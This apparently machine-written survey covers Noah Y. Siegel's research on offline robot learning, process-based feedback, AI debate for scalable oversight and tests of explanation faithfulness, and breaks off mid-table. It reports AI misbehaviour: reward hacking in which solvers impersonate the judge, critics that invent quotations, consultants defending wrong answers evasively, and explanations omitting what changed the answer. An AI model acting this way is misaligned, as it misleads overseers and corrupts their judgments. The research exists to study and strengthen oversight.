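# Noah Y. Siegel's research on scalable oversight and the faithfulness of model explanations

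## From robot learning to the oversight of language models

Noah Y. Siegel is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind and University College London. His early papers are about robots that learn to move and to handle objects. Since 2024 he has worked mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He studies how a person can supervise a model that has more knowledge than the person does, and whether people can trust a model's explanation of its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists both of his affiliations and gives him as the corresponding author.

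dblp's *Noah Y. Siegel*, his page in an online bibliography of computer science, begins in 2019 with papers on robot control. He then joined the large teams behind two robot soccer papers in the journal *Science Robotics*: *From motor control to team play in simulated humanoid football* (2022) and *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). The change of subject was gradual. A paper on how to train language models to reason came out in 2022, between the two soccer papers, and Nicolas Heess, a co-author on much of the robot work, also co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers on model explanations. Another bibliography page, *Noah Y. Siegel* on csauthors.net, counts at least 25 papers from 2019 to 2026, with some preprints and their conference versions listed separately. Siegel is first author of the 2020 robot-learning paper described below and of the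 2024 and 2025 explanation papers, second author of the 2024 study of AI debate, and last author of the 2026 paper.

### Supervision and explanation

Developers shape a language model partly by rating its outputs and training it towards those that rate well. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. A rater who cannot follow a long proof or a large program may reward one that only looks right, and so train the model to produce work that looks right. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker supervisor accurately judge the work of a more capable AI. Writing for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) call this aim "amplified oversight" in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team's work in this area is mostly on forms of debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, and most of that work is still unpublished.

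Giving the supervisor an AI assistant can improve their judgments, but it can also make them less accurate. Shah and Farquhar describe a study in which human raters checked the factual claims in AI outputs. Evidence gathered by an AI helped the raters a lot. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and stated confidence could lead them to trust it too much, and their accuracy fell.

So an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge correctly. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it reports the factors that produced the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the difference with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. A model asked whether each has heart disease gives different answers, so age must have mattered. If the model explains one of those answers by discussing chest pain and blood pressure but leaves out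 age, a doctor might find the explanation sensible even though it is unfaithful.

There is no strong reason to expect the two properties to occur together. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, observe that human annotators rate models' explanations highly, and that the most human-like explanation may not be the most faithful. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that self-explanations, the accounts models give of their own answers, are unlikely to come from real introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because of bias, invention or a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

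Shah and Farquhar think this kind of pessimism went too far about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. They accept that it is often unfaithful, but mostly on easy tasks that the model could have solved without it. On a hard task, the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, so the steps should be informative. That seems a good argument for reasoning that comes before the answer. It gives much less support to an explanation written afterwards, because the model didn't need that text to reach its answer.

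### Learning from recorded robot data

Siegel's best-documented robot paper is about a different problem, which is how to learn from old recordings without trusting estimates that the recordings cannot support. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. At each step it is in a state $s$ (for a robot arm, the positions and speeds of its joints and of the blocks in front of it), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

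In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more by trial and error. This suits robotics, where collecting new experience takes machine time and human attention. Although "off-policy" algorithms can learn from data that another policy produced, Fujimoto and co-workers found that applying them naively to fixed data on continuous control tasks produced policies much worse than the ones that had generated the data. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020) start from this finding in *Keep Doing What Worked*.

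The problem comes from the action value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. A neural network estimates $Q$ from the recorded actions. It also gives estimates for actions that appear nowhere in the recordings, and these are sometimes much too high. Training then pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, and so towards these errors. The estimate for one state also depends on estimates for the states that follow, so a single inflated value spreads to the states before it. A robot that could still practise would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but a robot limited to fixed data cannot do this.

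Recordings from several tasks can also teach the algorithm the wrong behaviour. If half the data show an arm lifting a block and the other half show it setting the block down, both patterns are consistent and easy to learn, but one is wrong for the task. Siegel and colleagues consider this more damaging than random data, because random behaviour has no pattern to learn.

Their remedy repeats a cycle of estimating, filtering and improving, starting with an estimate of the current policy's action values. Training moves the network's $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, computed by averaging $Q$ over 20 actions drawn from the current policy. Many earlier methods instead used the action with the highest estimated value, which is more likely to be an overestimate.

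Next the algorithm fits a "prior", a second policy that imitates the recorded actions, but only those that turned out well. The authors call it the advantage-weighted behavior model, or ABM. Its parameters $\theta$ maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\; f\big(R(\tau_{t:N})-\hat V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where

$$R(\tau_{t:N})=\sum_{j=t}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)+\gamma^{\,N-t}\,\hat V(s_N).$$

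Here $\tau$ is a snippet of recording from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\hat V(s)$ is the estimated value of state $s$ under the current policy. The term $\log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ trains the prior to make the recorded action likely. $R$ is the sum of the rewards in the recording from step $t$ onwards and the estimated value of the state where the snippet ends. The step function $f$ equals 1 if $R$ is at least $\hat V(s_t)$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current policy is expected to earn 10 from some state. Ignoring the discount, a snippet that earned 7 from there and ended in a state worth 4 scores 11 and is kept. If it had ended in a state worth 2, it would score 9 and be dropped. Early on, when the policy is poor, almost every snippet is kept. The threshold rises as the policy improves, until only the best snippets remain. Siegel and his coauthors also tried smoother choices of $f$,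 such as an exponential, and found no significant difference.

The last part of the cycle improves the policy while keeping it close to the prior:

$$\pi_{i+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot|s)\big)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

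The chosen policy has the highest estimated action value, averaged over recorded states, of any policy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the prior. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match. The best solution is $\pi(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{prior}}(a|s)\exp(\hat Q(s,a)/\eta)$, where the constant $\eta$ depends on $\epsilon$. It multiplies the prior's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value. An action with very low probability under the prior therefore stays unlikely unless its estimated value is extremely high, which protects the policy from the network's most inaccurate value estimates.

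Siegel and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies from the DeepMind control suite, a standard set of movement tasks. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm, MPO, from five random starting points (seeds) per body and kept either the first 10,000 episodes of each run or only the first 2,000, when the behaviour was still poor. They then tested it on a simulated Sawyer robot arm with seven block tasks, from reaching for a green block to stacking it on a yellow one and moving the arm away. The comparison included a prior that imitates all the data without filtering it, MPO with no prior, and their own versions of two earlier offline methods, BCQ and BEAR. The table gives average rewards per episode, and its control suite results use 10,000 episodes per seed.

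| Task | ABM prior + MPO | Plain prior + MPO | MPO alone | BCQ | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 907.4 | 891.8 | 496.2 | 914.9 | 843 |
| Hopper | 539.3 | 453.8 | 599.2 | 341.2 | 425 |
| Quadruped | 786.6 | 710.8 | 465.6 | 621.4 | 674 |
| Walker | 843.0 | 817.7 | 891.9 | 869.5 | 814 |
| Arm: reach | 182.3 | 178.3 | 178.3 | 172.6 | 176.9 |
| Arm: stack | 109.9 | 86.9 | 17.5 | 39.3 | 67.8 |
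| Arm: stack and leave | 77.9 | 53.5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 34.6 |

The control-suite results are mixed. MPO alone, which was expected to fail offline, had the higher final score on the hopper and the walker, though its learning was reportedly unstable. With a different optimiser, the version with the ABM prior beat the unregularised one on all four bodies. On the 2,000-episode data, the method did slightly better than the best recorded episodes. The results on the arm are much clearer. Every method can reach for a block, but the filter makes a large difference in stacking, which is rare in the data and requires actions that conflict with lifting. On the hardest task, the ABM prior alone scored 47.3 and the policy trained with it scored 77.9, so the method does more than copy good recordings.

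The researchers also used the recordings to teach the arm two tasks it had not been given during data collection, which were moving the green block to the centre of the workspace and moving it to a corner. They wrote a reward function for each task and used it to score the old data, and the arm learned both tasks without any new practice.

Finally, they tested the offline method on a physical Sawyer arm. The arm had originally needed over 200 hours of training to master stack-and-leave, mostly because a real arm moves slowly. Using about two weeks of logs, the offline method relearned all seven tasks in under 12 hours, with similar performance. Those 12 hours do not include collecting the logs, so the method saves time when someone reuses existing data. They ran only their own method on the real arm because evaluation was costly, so the test shows that the approach is practical but not that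 it outperforms the alternatives.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

By 2022 Siegel was also working on language models. With eight others, he co-wrote *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), which compares rewarding a model for its final answer alone (outcome-based feedback) with rewarding it for each step of its written reasoning (process-based feedback).

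The difference matters because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In one problem from the study, a man uses six face masks a day, and the task is to find how many he needs for two days. A model trained only on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12. This solution would pass a check of the final answer but would mislead a pupil trying to learn from it.

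The team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured answer error, the share of test problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains a wrong step. In the most process-based training, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the most outcome-based training, it generated many solutions and was trained on those that reached the right answer.

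The authors also trained reward models, which score a solution step by step and can pick the best of 96 attempts. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer. A process-supervised model learns from human judgements of whether the steps so far are correct. Either can also guide further training by reinforcement learning.

| Training | Choice among 96 attempts | Answer error | Trace error |
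|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
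| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on final answers, but outcome feedback needed far less human labelling, with one to four tokens (word fragments) per problem instead of the hundreds in a full solution. Training on answers alone led to clearly worse reasoning. The trace error figures are noisy because they come from 200 problems per model and raters often disagreed about whether a whole solution was sound. If an error counts only when both raters flag it, the 19.8% falls to 7.9% and the 11.4% to 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. Training on human solutions still does better under either rule.

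The low trace error of the outcome-supervised reward model is surprising because its training included no labels showing which steps were correct. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn against expecting the same result in other settings. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards correct steps. Elsewhere, bad conduct can improve the outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

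This is also their longer-term argument for process-based feedback. An assistant trained on overall satisfaction can be rewarded for steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If a supervisor instead judges each action on its merits, a later change in the user's tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. They present this as a motivation that experiments have yet to test. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a later study that cites the paper, favoured process supervision more strongly and found its process-supervised reward model "much more reliable", but it too left open whether the result holds outside mathematics.

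The 2022 paper is only loosely connected to the robot work. It says that imitating reasoning filtered by results is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning methods that imitate high-reward behaviour, and it cites MPO among those methods. *Keep Doing What Worked* combined MPO with its filtered prior, but the 2022 paper does not cite it.

The paper has stronger links to Siegel's later research. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not match the reasoning inside the model, most of which happens in the network's activations, so a supervisor who approves every step may still be approving an account that differs from how the model reached its answer. They also note that judging steps takes more expertise than judging results. For example, anyone can measure how much power a computer chip uses, but criticising each decision in its layout takes a chip designer. They argue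 that process-based feedback can compete with outcome-based feedback in general only if people come to understand more, and they suggest debate between AIs as one aid.

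## Debate and consultancy with weaker models as judges

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable debaters argue before a less capable judge. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case, so the judge does not have to find them alone. The proposal is mainly about training. AIs that learn by playing this game should ideally settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The hope is that in every such equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Later theoretical work used the mathematics of interactive proofs to show that a very limited judge could, in principle, supervise complex tasks this way.

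The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge could not. In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and co-workers found in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-workers got better results with language models as debaters, and found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

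However, a judge who cannot see the text will benefit from almost any accurate quotation, even if the argument around it is poor. In Khan's experiments, verified quotes alone helped judges more than quotes and arguments together, so the debaters may have been useful mainly for looking things up. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less able. Kenton and Siegel are equal first authors.

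### The tasks and the six protocols

The researchers built nine tasks from existing datasets, reduced every question to two possible answers and sampled 128 questions per task. In the three extractive tasks, the debaters can read an article that the judge cannot, and a tool checks whether the passages they quote appear in it. The five closed tasks have no article, and the debaters and judge have the same information. They cover school and college subjects, grade-school arithmetic, formal logic, common misconceptions and very hard science questions. The last task is multimodal, with college-level questions about images that both the debaters and the judge can see.

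In the main experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Newer models replaced all four long ago, so their scores are now of historical interest. Using models in place of human judges made the study cheaper and faster, but it still took about five million model calls.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Who picks the side |
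|---|---|---|
| Answering without the article | The question and the two answers | Nobody argues |
| Answering with the article | The same, plus the full article (extractive tasks only) | Nobody argues |
| Consultancy | One AI's case and its replies to the judge's questions | The researchers, who have it argue for each answer in separate runs |
| Debate | Two AIs' opposing cases over three rounds | The researchers |
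| Open consultancy | As in consultancy | The consultant |
| Open debate | As in debate | One debater, the "protagonist"; its opponent gets the other answer |

In one recorded consultancy, the question was when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant had to defend a wrong answer. It claimed that a program had done this in 1996. When the judge asked for the names of the program and the player, the consultant gave a vaguer claim about a program called Handtalk. When the judge pressed it again, it blamed poor records. The judge chose the other answer, 2016.

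Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. They also point out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use of an AI system, where one model defends its answer and a person asks follow-up questions.

The open protocols are closer to ordinary use in another way, because the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and Siegel's team reused existing arguments instead of generating new ones. They kept the consultancies in which the consultant's side matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. In the debates, they labelled the debater whose side matched as the protagonist. The consultant therefore never chose a side, and it was still told in its prompt that "winning the game is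 the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

### Why it matters who picks the side

Suppose a judge always believes the consultant. If the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, the judge scores 50%. If the consultant chooses which side to argue, the same judge scores 84% on closed tasks without being any more discerning, because Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer to 84% of those questions. The model chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions and 71% of multimodal ones. In both arrangements, the judge scores 0% on questions where the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

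More generally, the judge's accuracy $A$ is

$$A = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $p$ is the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and when it is wrong. Imagine a more sceptical judge who is correct 80% of the time in both cases. This judge scores 80% whoever picks the side, which is slightly below the believer's 84% when the consultant picks.

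The sceptic is still far more useful for training. It approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so rewards based on its verdicts push the model towards right answers. The believer approves everything, so the model gets no signal about which 16% of its answers are wrong.

The example also shows why assigned consultancy is a weak baseline. The consultant has to defend a wrong answer on half the questions, though the model would choose a wrong answer on only 16% of the closed questions. The judge also hears no opposing argument, whereas in a debate someone always argues for the right answer. Kenton and colleagues defend assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But they concede that it is probably easy to beat because half the assigned answers are wrong.

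### What the 2024 experiments found

Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. The researchers call the gap on multimodal tasks significant in their main text but list it as an exception in an appendix, so that result is less secure. Debate did less well against the harder baseline of a judge who answers alone.

On extractive tasks, three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than when they answered alone without the article. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did not improve. Every judge was most accurate when it read the article itself.

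On closed tasks, debate significantly helped only GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037, meaning that a gap this large would arise 3.7% of the time if debate made no difference). The difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone. The researchers put most weight on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, because Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. This is reasonable, but it leaves one modest p-value as the main evidence that debate helps when the judge and debaters have the same information. The multimodal task adds little, because only Pro 1.5 could process images, and its results with and without debate did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

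The open protocols give a better reason to prefer debate. In open consultancy, the consultant was about equally convincing to the judges whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one, like the believer in the example. In open debate, the judges were much better at noticing when the protagonist was wrong, though somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right. This benefit does not show up in overall accuracy, which was higher for open consultancy on extractive tasks.

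Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a reason to accept the trade-off in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When a judge endorses a wrong answer, the model learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

Changes to the set-up made little difference. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying. Giving the judge six worked examples did not help. Asking it to reason in writing before its verdict made no difference or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the better reasoning it was given.

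The researchers also tried having each debater write four arguments and submit the one that Pro 1.5 rated most persuasive. This did not make judges noticeably more accurate than having each debater write only one. The researchers took this as a mildly bad sign for debate, since choosing the most persuasive argument is a simple way to approximate training debaters to persuade. They also took it as a mildly bad sign that extra rounds didn't help, because answering an opponent's points is a large part of what debate is supposed to offer.

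To measure persuasiveness, they gave each debater an Elo rating, the kind of score used for chess players. Debater $i$, with rating $E_i$, should beat debater $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_j-E_i)/500}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61% of the time. They rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with one attempt and with four. All five did better when arguing for the right answer. On extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than in earlier work, and on closed tasks there was little trend.

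A small set of failed debates may be the most informative evidence. The researchers read 24 closed-task transcripts in which Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, chose wrongly. In 11 of the 12 from the logic task, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly without the judge making use of it. The 12 failures on common misconceptions had more varied causes. Half came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater could interpret in its favour.

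### How much optimism the results allow

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic about debate for two reasons. They had only prompted their models to debate, without training them to do it, whereas the theory is about debaters that have learned from the judge's verdicts. The judges' training also probably favoured answering questions over assessing arguments.

The first reason explains why a weak result does not refute debate, but it is not evidence that debate works. The second fits the logic transcripts better, and researchers could test it without much effort.

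The study's most encouraging finding, the advantage of arguing for the truth, may be due partly to the debaters' earlier training. That training rewarded honesty, among other qualities, and may have made them worse at defending falsehoods. A model willing to deceive might not have the same handicap. The study also used no human judges, and its debaters were far from superhuman.

### Better judges and better critics

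*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tests whether training helps the judge. The judges learned from 500 examples, either answering questions alone or judging debates about them. With GPT-4o as the debater, both weak judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, were about 6 points more accurate with debate than without. When the same model judged and debated, the results were uneven. GPT-3.5 went from 69.2% to 69.75% and GPT-4o mini from 73.0% to 77.65%, while GPT-4o's rise from 79.8% to 82.85% was not significant. These results support the idea that the 2024 judges did badly partly because judging debates was unfamiliar to them.

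*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models its debate game on the 2024 study and varies the players' general ability. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were not harder to judge. This is encouraging, but it assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

Elasky and his co-authors avoided the weak baseline. One model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. In debate, a critic also assesses the solution, and neither has to argue for a position it would reject. They measured judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions so that a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With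 a simpler prompt, the gain in one of those three was only 7 points.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Failing the second condition resembles what went wrong in the 2024 logic debates. Rebuttals had no measurable effect once the judge had seen the critic's opening, which also matches the earlier result on rounds.

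Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A summary of the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, attributes the split to a minimum level of judge ability, but according to the paper itself, raw judge ability does not predict the split.

Cooperation between consultants may work better than debate for very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of consultants.

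### Training the debaters

Two years later, a Google DeepMind team that again included Siegel ran the experiment that the 2024 paper had called for. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on hard mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the ordinary version, which they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model earns reward when the judge accepts its solution. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If the share of votes in favour is $r$, the solver earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$.

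This kind of training risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Without a critic, this happened quickly. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or another participant. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, and the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept its gains.

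| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The two-point difference is small, and the researchers consider the stability more important. Outside mathematics, developers often have no answer key to show when accuracy has started to fall, so a method that stays at its peak accuracy has an advantage not shown in the table.

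The experiment also revises the 2024 result on rounds. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Letting the solver answer the critic then kept the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, though the extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

The team partly addressed the worry about honest debaters by telling the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to deceive.

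In a subject where answers are easy to check, debate made the solver more accurate but did not make the critic honest. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length, exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won almost every time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words prevented it, but they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. In a separate test, the critic learned only slowly when the team rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict.

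### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Accuracy did not change significantly with a single consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). The consultancy result is consistent with the overtrust in the rater study that Shah and Farquhar describe.

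These results favour debate, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the debate group started below chance. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The p-value for that change is 1.0, so it gives no statistical support for the claim. Pooling several people's verdicts looks more promising, as the group's weighted-vote accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

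AI judges gave mixed results on the same material. When the researchers gave them no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068). The comparison with the human participants is uneven because these models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. Still, Carro and colleagues found no comparable gains for AI judges in most of their other settings, which is a reason for caution about using weak models to predict how debate will work with people.

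## Testing whether explanations mention the words that changed the answer

Omissions are hard to notice in an explanation that sounds right, and a person who asks a single model to explain its answer has no opponent to point them out, as there would be in a debate. Siegel's work on explanations therefore begins with a narrow question that experiments can answer, which is whether a model's explanation mentions a word when inserting that word changes the model's answer.

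In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers had both called faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model reached its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text of the explanation, so only an explanation written before the answer can have it. Explanatory faithfulness applies whether the model explains before answering ("explain-then-predict", which includes chain of thought) or afterwards ("predict-then-explain").

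The paper is about explanatory faithfulness, and it gives two reasons for measuring this separately from whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. First, as models improve, they can solve more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so it may be hard to make their answers depend on it. Second, text can affect the answer without being informative. A model might come to use words differently from people, by accident or under pressure from training, and its answer could then depend on text that misleads a human reader.

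### The Counterfactual Test and its flaws

Large networks are hard to interpret, so a tester needs a factor known to have affected the answer. The Counterfactual Test (CT), which Pepa Atanasova, Oana-Maria Camburu and co-workers introduced in 2023, creates one. The tester inserts a word into the question and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word mattered, and the new explanation should mention it. The model's unfaithfulness score is the share of these cases in which the explanation omits the word.

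Siegel and his co-authors, including Camburu, found two flaws in this test. One is that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since the question always contains the inserted word. The reader then learns nothing about which words mattered. The CT doesn't detect this because it doesn't measure whether explanations leave out words that made no difference.

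The CT also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, because it can change the model's top choice. One that moves it from 1% to 49% does not count, although the shift is 24 times as large.

### Measuring influence by degree

To measure the size of a shift, the authors use the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's answer probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

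$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $x$. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to answers that had none before.

One of their examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model reads a text and judges whether a hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or false (contradiction). The text describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" cut the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. Half the sum of the two changes is 0.70. The model explained that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. The logic is poor, but the explanation mentions the inserted word.

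The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. Because a mention is a yes-or-no matter, the correlation can be written as

$$\mathrm{CCT}=\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{M}-\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{\neg M}}{\mathrm{SD}(\mathrm{TVD})}\sqrt{\frac{n_M\,n_{\neg M}}{(n_M+n_{\neg M})^2}}.$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{M}$ is the average distance for the $n_M$ words that explanations mention, $\overline{\mathrm{TVD}}_{\neg M}$ is the average for the $n_{\neg M}$ words that they omit, and SD is the standard deviation. The score is positive if the mentioned words had more influence on average than the omitted ones. It is 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence, and its maximum is 1.

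*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, the follow-up paper by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), includes examples of a success and a failure by the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the successful example, a teacher tells her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants the class to enjoy the trip. Changing "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy" moved the model's answer from neutral to contradiction, a distance of 0.97, and its explanation mentioned "exultantly".

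In the other, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model assigned 99.8% probability to "neutral" and explained that he could be sweeping inside. When "greyish" was added before "building", the model assigned 93.8% to "entailment", a distance of 0.94 between the two predictions. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This explanation did not mention "greyish", and it relied on the same fact that the first explanation had treated as inconclusive. A reader who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

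### Results with Llama 2

The 2024 experiments used three sizes of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and three datasets: e-SNLI, ECQA (common-sense questions with five options) and ComVE (pairs of sentences, one of which violates common sense). The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt contained 20 solved examples with explanations written by people for the model to imitate. The researchers inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and kept the 20% of insertions that another model rated most sensible. A program then searched each explanation for the inserted word or another form of it.

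| Model and order | CT unfaithfulness: e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | CCT: e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, explains after | 32.5% | 30.4% | 81.3% | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 7B, explains before | 43.5% | 31.7% | 78.7% | 0.141 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
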